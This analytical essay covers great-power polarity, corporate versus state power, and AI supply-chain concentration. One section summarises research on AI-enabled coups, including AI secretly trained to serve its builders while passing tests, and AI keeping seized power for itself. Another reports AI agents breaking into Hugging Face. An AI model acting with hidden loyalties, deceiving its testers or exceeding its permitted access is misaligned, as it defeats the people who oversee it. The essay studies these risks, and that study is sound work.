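The EU would pass all of Lind's thresholds if it were a state. Its output at purchasing power parity is 95 percent of America's, and its members together have roughly as many military personnel as the United States. The United States, the EU and Japan, counted as one actor, spend about $1.4 trillion a year on their armed forces, just over half the world total.

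Adding up allied budgets exaggerates what allies can do. Twenty-seven European armies pay for separate headquarters and buy many kinds of tank. More importantly, each government decides for itself whether to fight, as the G7 allies did over Hormuz.

A better method would count only the share of allied spending that Washington could rely on. China falls below Lind's threshold only if that share is nearly nine-tenths. If it were half, China would be at 26 percent, and there would again be two great powers. That share also depends on the dispute. It might be high if Russia attacked a NATO member and much lower in a war over Taiwan. When Trump demanded Greenland, some allies opposed the United States.

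So including allies does not make the case for one pole much stronger, unless they follow American orders as reliably as the US army does. Pooling allies' power is more useful for estimating who would win a particular war than for counting the actors in the world.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a state with a single chain of command depends on the people in it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards to follow him. A ruler needs thousands of people to arrest his opponents, collect taxes and patrol his cities, and they can refuse.

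The people leaders depend on have sometimes refused to cooperate at decisive moments. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Civil servants would not take his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The Soviet Union itself collapsed by the end of the year, which Wendt cites as evidence that a group's members can always renegotiate its intentions.

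In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the building. Within about three hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent other units, which killed at least hundreds of people. His refusal was not enough because the government could find other generals. Still, a leader planning a coup can't be sure in advance how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty probably prevents many coups.

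### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs to persuade people to do it. A very small group, or even one person, could then take over a state, including an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen.

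A head of government or a general could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Eventually an illegal order would go to AI systems built to follow it, and there would be no one in between who could object.

The loyalty could also be secret. The people who build an AI system might train it to serve them while behaving normally in every test. An army could then buy robots that passed its security checks and later turned on the government. Such a plot might need only a few engineers, whereas a conspiracy among human officers must recruit many people, any of whom could report it.

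A few people at an AI company or in a government might have sole access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They could use them to gain influence for months before attempting anything that looked like a coup.

All three cases are dangerous because fewer people's consent matters. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state has ever been the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. An army of obedient machines would bring a state closer to that description than any has come so far. It would have one chain of command and no parts that could act alone, and a single person might be giving the orders.

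Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI developers set and enforce rules against such uses, search their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not affect all of that work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. It recommends sharing access to the best AI widely, both within and across countries.

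### Objections

No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on machines that can replace people in armies and ministries. Besides writing software and analysing intelligence, those machines would have to hold bridges and guard prisoners. Building enough robots for these jobs would take years, during which legislators and officers could see what was happening, so there is good reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup could come without warning. But the plotters might not need to replace everyone. Those of 1991 already controlled most of the Soviet state and lacked a few hundred men willing to storm one building.

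AI systems might also refuse. Developers could train them to obey the law over any individual, and if that training worked reliably, the systems would be harder to bribe or frighten than a human officer. But human soldiers differ, so a coup can stall when some of them hesitate, while thousands of copies of one AI system would tend to make the same decision. Either nearly all of them would refuse an illegal order or nearly all would carry it out, depending on how well a small number of people had trained and tested them.

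A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that attempts at a human takeover would make an AI takeover more likely. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. But a successful coup that left its human leader in charge would be some evidence that the AI was doing what its owner wanted.

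The plotters could reduce this risk by keeping some human forces, but then they would again depend on people who might refuse. They might also underestimate the risk, as people who stage coups often do. So the objection is a reason to think the plotters would be less likely to end up ruling, but little reason to think they would be less likely to try.

Whether a state counts as one actor matters for forecasts that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine and note that it is unclear whether a state that won such a race could stay internally stable. An American victory might leave Congress and the courts with as much authority as they have now, or with none if a president or the head of an AI company controlled the winning system and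 no longer needed other people to carry out his orders.

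## Do the largest companies have power comparable to that of states?

No count of great powers includes a company, because a pole is by definition a state. But some companies take in more money than most governments, and one of them, SpaceX, runs the satellite network that much of the Ukrainian army uses to communicate.

### Revenue, taxes and output

Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2017), in *States versus Corporations*, ranked companies and countries together by revenue in 2016, using government income, mostly taxes, as a country's revenue. The top 100 contained 71 companies and 29 countries. The first nine were all countries, each with more than $500 billion. Walmart came tenth with $482 billion, ahead of Spain and Australia. In an article for Brink News, the researchers concluded that apart from the very largest states, companies and states are "essentially on par" in economic power.

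Comparing Walmart's revenue with that of Spain's government is crude, as those who make the comparison acknowledge. Walmart spent about $361 billion of its $482 billion in revenue on the goods it sold, so its managers could not have used that money for anything else and still stocked the stores. Spain's government also had commitments, such as pensions, but it did not have to buy goods for resale to raise its tax revenue.

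Other writers often compare a company's revenue with a country's GDP, which is worse. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $3. Their revenues total $6, but they add only $3 to GDP, because GDP counts only the final sale. The company figure comparable to GDP is value added, which is revenue minus what the company pays other businesses for goods and services.

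| 2016, $ billion | Walmart | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (for Spain, the government's) | 482 | 461 |
| Value added (for Spain, GDP) | at most 121 | about 1,230 |

Walmart's revenue equaled 39 percent of Spain's GDP, but its value added equaled at most 10 percent of that GDP. The true figure is lower, because Walmart also bought electricity, advertising and transport from other businesses.

The ranking has other faults. Its $200 billion figure for India seems to cover only the central government, although India's states also collect a lot of tax. And the Chinese state controls 13 of the 14 Chinese companies on the list, so their size is hardly evidence that companies rival states.

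Market value is even less comparable to GDP, because it reflects all the profits that investors expect in the future, while GDP covers one year. Investors valued Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), roughly what Switzerland produces in a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $67 billion a year.

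Even a perfect comparison of size would be a poor measure of control. Walmart's operating profit in 2016, about $24 billion, exceeded Spain's military spending, but Walmart had no legal right to raise an army.

Even without armies, large companies have power over states because they can move elsewhere. Babic and his co-authors point out that a multinational can move production between countries and avoid taxes and rules it dislikes. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland did not want the money and joined Apple in fighting the order because its economy relied heavily on American companies. The EU's highest court ruled against them both in 2024. Apple had strong influence over Ireland, a country of five million people, but much less over the EU, a union of 27 states.

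### The network of corporate ownership

Companies may be more powerful together than separately. The best-known study of this, *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011), traced who owned the world's multinationals in 2007. It started with 43,060 multinationals and followed every chain of shareholdings leading to or from them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders, joined by about a million ownership ties.

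They then turned ownership into control. Under their simplest rule, anyone who holds more than half of a company controls all of it, and the other shareholders control none of it. A shareholder's total control over the network is:

network control = revenue of the companies it controls + the network control of those companies

Suppose an investor owns 60 percent of a company with $10 billion in revenue, and that company owns 60 percent of another with $20 billion. The investor is entitled to only 36 percent of the second company's profits (0.6 × 0.6). But she controls the first company, which controls the second, so the formula attributes the full $30 billion in revenue to her. When companies own shares in each other in a loop, the formula counts the same revenue repeatedly, and much of the study's technical work went into correcting this.

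Just 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over all the multinationals' revenue. A core of companies owned most of one another's shares, and 147 of them held nearly 40 percent of the control. Three-quarters of the core were banks, fund managers and other financial firms. Vitali and colleagues called the leading companies in the core an economic "super-entity". They also tried two more cautious rules for assigning control, which left some to minority shareholders, and found much the same concentration.

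The phrase "super-entity" suggests a single actor, but nobody has shown that the core ever behaved like one, as Vitali and colleagues acknowledge. They also note the argument that financial firms usually buy shares for the returns and don't try to run the company, although they cite evidence that some do. The financial crisis provided a rough test a year after their data ended. Lehman Brothers, one of the 50 most powerful shareholders in the study, went bankrupt in September 2008 because other banks would not lend to it or buy it. Governments then had to rescue many of the other top 50 shareholders.

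The formula also measures companies by revenue, so it double-counts, as the Walmart comparison does. If a shareholder controls both a steelmaker and the carmaker that buys its steel, the formula counts the value of the steel twice.

Since 2007, investors have moved a great deal of money into index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list instead of choosing those expected to do best. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate index investing and together manage well over $25 trillion. In 2017, Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo found that the three combined were the largest shareholder in 88 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

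The money belongs to their customers, but the fund managers generally cast the votes. Those votes can matter. In 2021 a tiny fund called Engine No. 1, with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because the three giants backed some or all of its candidates. But they usually vote with management, and an index fund can't threaten to sell a company's shares while the company stays in the index. Governments can also take fund managers to court over how they vote, as Texas and ten other American states did in 2024, when they sued all three, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production.

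### Bremmer and Walt

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021) that a few technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space because they write and enforce the rules there. His leading example was from January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Trump was still president, and no court or legislature had told the companies to suspend him.

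Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* that states still have the most important powers. They have armed forces and police, make the law, and control the territory where every data centre and employee has to be. They can also imprison people, whereas companies are limited to lesser sanctions such as closing someone's account.

Babic and colleagues trace the debate over corporate and state power to the 1970s, when Raymond Vernon described states and multinationals as two systems in tension and Robert Gilpin answered that multinationals flourished because they suited the United States, the strongest state. Susan Strange later took the opposite view from Gilpin, writing that markets had become "the masters over the governments of states" on many crucial issues (quoted in Reis, 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*).

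Events after 2021 mostly support Walt. Trump returned to office, and in January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. China had already shown that a technology company can do little against a determined government. In November 2020, its regulators stopped the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

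But Bremmer's argument does not depend on companies winning such a fight. Governments leave most decisions about what billions of people see online to the companies, and those decisions take effect unless a government reverses them. Reis adds that governments hold back partly because they often gain more by using a powerful company than by restraining it.

### The East India Company

Walt's argument depends on companies lacking force, law and territory. The English East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, eventually had all three, on a scale that no company today comes close to. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. It ran courts, minted coins and signed treaties, and by the early nineteenth century it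 had around 200,000 soldiers.

Parliament still took it apart, in stages:

- In 1773, after the company ran out of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in the same year passed a law limiting its independence.
- In 1784 Parliament set up a board of ministers with authority over the company's political and military decisions in India.
- In 1813 it ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the company's trading altogether, leaving it only as an administrator.
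- In 1858, after a huge rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. The company was dissolved in 1874.

The company had a bigger army than many kings, but it did not fight Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where they could be arrested, and it operated under a charter that Parliament had to renew. It also needed the Royal Navy. When the Crown took over the army, some of the company's European soldiers protested, but they wanted a bounty or a discharge, not the company's return. The government let about 10,000 of them go home.

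This supports Walt, but it offers only limited reassurance. Parliament took 85 years to bring the company fully under state control, partly because many of its members owned the company's shares. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, so the company could start a war before anyone at home could object. Long before Parliament took full control, the company was governing Bengal, so for people there it already had the power of a state.

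### Anthropic and the Commerce Department

In 2026 the US government used its power over a leading AI company more openly than it had before. That February, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

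On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws,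 all of which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and it had often done so to stop sales of chip equipment to China. It is much less clear that someone abroad who types a question into a model running on an American server has received an export. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the export rules, and that the bill would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

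Anthropic still obeyed the legal order at once, although, according to Bove, it had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models were back on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious use. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

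Other companies took notice. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides when powerful models come out, even though Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement and promised a voluntary framework instead. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, so nobody outside could say exactly which models it covered, as Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions*.

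States can also use the courts against these companies. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI has to respond to the suit even if it ultimately fails.

In June 2026, a letter from one government department was enough to shut off a leading company's best products worldwide. This is very strong evidence for Walt's view, but it shows only that a government can stop a company from selling something. The government had not made Anthropic supply models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, the issue that started the quarrel. It could punish a company more easily than it could direct one, and the same is true of its dealings with foreign governments.

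Using the power also risked driving foreign buyers away from American AI. According to an industry source in Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could turn it off. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Companies sometimes have more leverage than governments. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. A Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for access to Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX. Musk switched the service on within hours, and the first terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian troops came to rely on Starlink to direct artillery, fly drones and communicate, and no other network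 could have replaced it.

That gave Musk influence over the war. In September 2022 Ukraine asked him to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with naval drones. He refused, saying later that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. A foreign businessman was thus able to restrict an operation by a state with hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

Bremmer's claim is strongest in this case. But Ukraine was in a weak position because it had no satellites of its own and no authority over SpaceX. The United States does have authority over SpaceX, which needs American licences to launch rockets and transmit signals. From 2023 the Pentagon also paid for part of Ukraine's service under a contract. In early 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals,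 though Musk denied it. If the report was right, Ukraine's dependence on Starlink also gave the American government leverage over Ukraine.

The American government depends on SpaceX too. In June 2025 Trump and Musk fell out in public, and Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts. Musk replied that he would retire Dragon, the spacecraft NASA uses to send astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat the same day. Trump did not cancel the contracts, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed them and found most too important to give up. Although the government could have seized the company in an emergency, it had no quick way to replace the rockets.

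A company therefore has most power over a government when it provides something essential that nobody else can, and when the government can't give it legal orders. Ukraine needed Starlink, had no substitute for it, and couldn't give SpaceX legal orders. Washington also needed SpaceX and had no substitute, but it could give the company legal orders. In June 2026 it could give Anthropic legal orders too, and other companies sold similar models.

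### Who controls Anthropic

If a company gained the power of a state, who ran it would matter as much as who runs a country. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out five kinds of stock.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
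| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On a few matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1 percent on most matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

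The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same way as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 percent of his or her shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. The arrangement ends once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge for now, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

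A study that infers control from ownership, as Vitali and colleagues' does, would give a badly wrong picture of who controls Anthropic. Amazon and Google have large stakes but no votes, and the two shares that carry most of the control have no claim on the company's profits.

Founders of other technology companies have kept control with special shares too. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual in giving outsiders a majority of the board, which is some protection against the founders abusing their position, though the public can't vote the trustees out either.

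Employees also limit what companies can do. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Reis argues that AI researchers have this influence because their skills are scarce and they can easily find other jobs. If AI systems take over more of the research, managers will need these researchers less, much as a ruler with an army of machines would need fewer soldiers.

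## How is control of advanced AI divided among firms and countries?

A developer can have the world's best AI model and still depend on half a dozen suppliers it does not control. Anthropic's founders control their company, but it owns very few of the chips that train and run its models, and rents most of them from Amazon and Google. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the world's best AI chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, knows how to build.

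### From gallium to chatbots

The supply chain begins with the mines and refineries that produce materials such as gallium and silicon. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine circuits on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chips fast enough to keep them running. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then joins logic and memory into a finished AI chip, usually one designed by Nvidia.

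Cloud companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, where developers use them to train models. Most people use the finished models through an app. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can download the model and run it independently of the developer.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper with figures as of July 2026, scores most of these layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Competition authorities use the index to judge how far a few participants dominate a market. It squares each participant's share, written as a fraction, and adds up the squares:

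HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. A market split 57, 22 and 21 percent among three firms, roughly the split in high-bandwidth memory, scores 10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²) = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it, here 2.4. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

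| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
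| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The AI supply chain generally becomes more concentrated closer to the raw materials. Akimitsu argues that geology does not explain this. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite, and it has 1.3 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. A country that already has large refineries can sell cheaply enough to drive out newcomers. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

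A gallium supplier can do harm by refusing to sell, because a factory that needs gallium can't finish its chips without it. Raising the price would do little harm. If gallium made up a ten-thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price increase would add less than a tenth of a percent to that cost.

Part of the rise in the table comes from a change of unit, since Akimitsu counts firms for models and cloud computing but countries for minerals. Counting countries throughout makes the rise much less steep. The three largest cloud firms are all American, so cloud computing would score at least 3,969. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data and American organisations released 68, which gives models a score of about 4,000. (Akimitsu's own figure for 2026 is 5,539, but it rests on only 23 models.)

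The score for model use is also probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many models. About 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July went to Chinese models. Its customers can switch models easily, whereas most people who use ChatGPT do so directly rather than through OpenRouter.

### Who has the computing power

The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, so it is only a rough guide to what a data centre can do.

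Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents.

The companies that build the best models use much less than that. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with each company's share of the 20 million added.

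| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3% |

Together these five used less than a third of the world's compute. Google could have tripled DeepMind's share by taking chips from its search engine, its advertising business and its cloud customers, though those paying customers include Anthropic.

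The ranking has probably changed since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it supplies to Google, more than OpenAI's entire use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives that figure and also reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and has passed between several companies. Rivals also rent data-centre capacity to one another, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google.

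China has much less computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimate that Horinger is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

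Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range would be only about 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

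Chip production is a better guide to how the two countries compare than a comparison of two sites, because China could spread its chips over many medium-sized data centres. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

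But Chinese developers have used far more compute than China owns. Through foreign cloud companies, they have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this year, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article. Ownership figures don't count this rented compute as China's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, and it also leaves smuggled chips out of China's total.

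China has an advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid. Still, cheap power is of limited use without chips, and Huawei's chips need more power than Nvidia's to do the same work.

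### How far apart the models are

The leading American developers are very close, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. When Epoch AI tried both models on tasks from its own staff's work, though, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

Researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, estimated in October that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about three to six months. They made the estimate in internal discussions, according to a report by The Information that Parekh (2026) relays in the newsletter *AI*. It is a third-hand judgement rather than a measurement, but DeepSeek's researchers know Chinese models well and had no obvious reason to overstate the American lead.

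A lag of a few months seems surprisingly short for an industry whose main chipmaker produces a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Rented and smuggled Nvidia chips partly explain why it is so short. American companies also use a large share of their compute to serve customers, about half in OpenAI's case in 2025, leaving less for developing new models. It also costs much less to follow methods others have discovered than to discover new ones.

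### What narrows a lead

Published research spreads quickly. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its method. Knowing that such a model was possible probably saved DeepSeek a good deal of searching.

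Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of its rivals' researchers more than $100 million each. These moves help keep American companies level with one another more than they help Chinese companies, because few senior researchers move from San Francisco to Beijing.

Open weights help everyone, including the leaders. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, for example, rivals in any country can run the model, alter it and study how it works.

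The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

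DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's answers, became impossible. By their figures, distillation has narrowed the gap by three to six months. It can't easily help Chinese developers overtake the Americans, because a model that has caught up has little left to copy.

### What widens a lead

Compute is so expensive that those in the lead can use money to get further ahead. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. It also estimates that everything now running at Horinger cost $6.4 billion to build.

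The United States exploits the same shortage through export controls. Since October 2022 it has limited sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But it later licensed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips there, and the Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million of one type, the H200, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China's government had also been blocking imports to push companies towards Chinese chips.

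Two days later a new American rule on rented chips came into force. It aims to stop companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

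Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres and used them to train its Kimi K3 model this summer. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Huawei's chips are not yet a full replacement for Nvidia's. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run its models, not to train them. According to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is poorly documented and buggy, which makes training on them slower and more expensive.

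The estimate of a three-to-six-month lag predates the new rule. Since a model takes months to train, any effect of the rule should appear in Chinese models in 2027. If those models are still only a few months behind, chips matter less than American officials believe.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that developers have released. A developer may have a better one that it uses only internally, so the gap between public models can differ from the real gap:

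real gap = public gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose the best Chinese model matches an American model that came out four months earlier. If the American company held its model for six months before releasing it, and the Chinese company held its model for one, the real gap is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months.

Delays of this length have happened. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months outsiders compared OpenAI's rivals with an older model. Chinese developers could also be holding models back, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks.

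Keeping a model internal also increases a company's lead. Competitors can't query the model to distil it, while the company's own researchers can use it to write code and run experiments.

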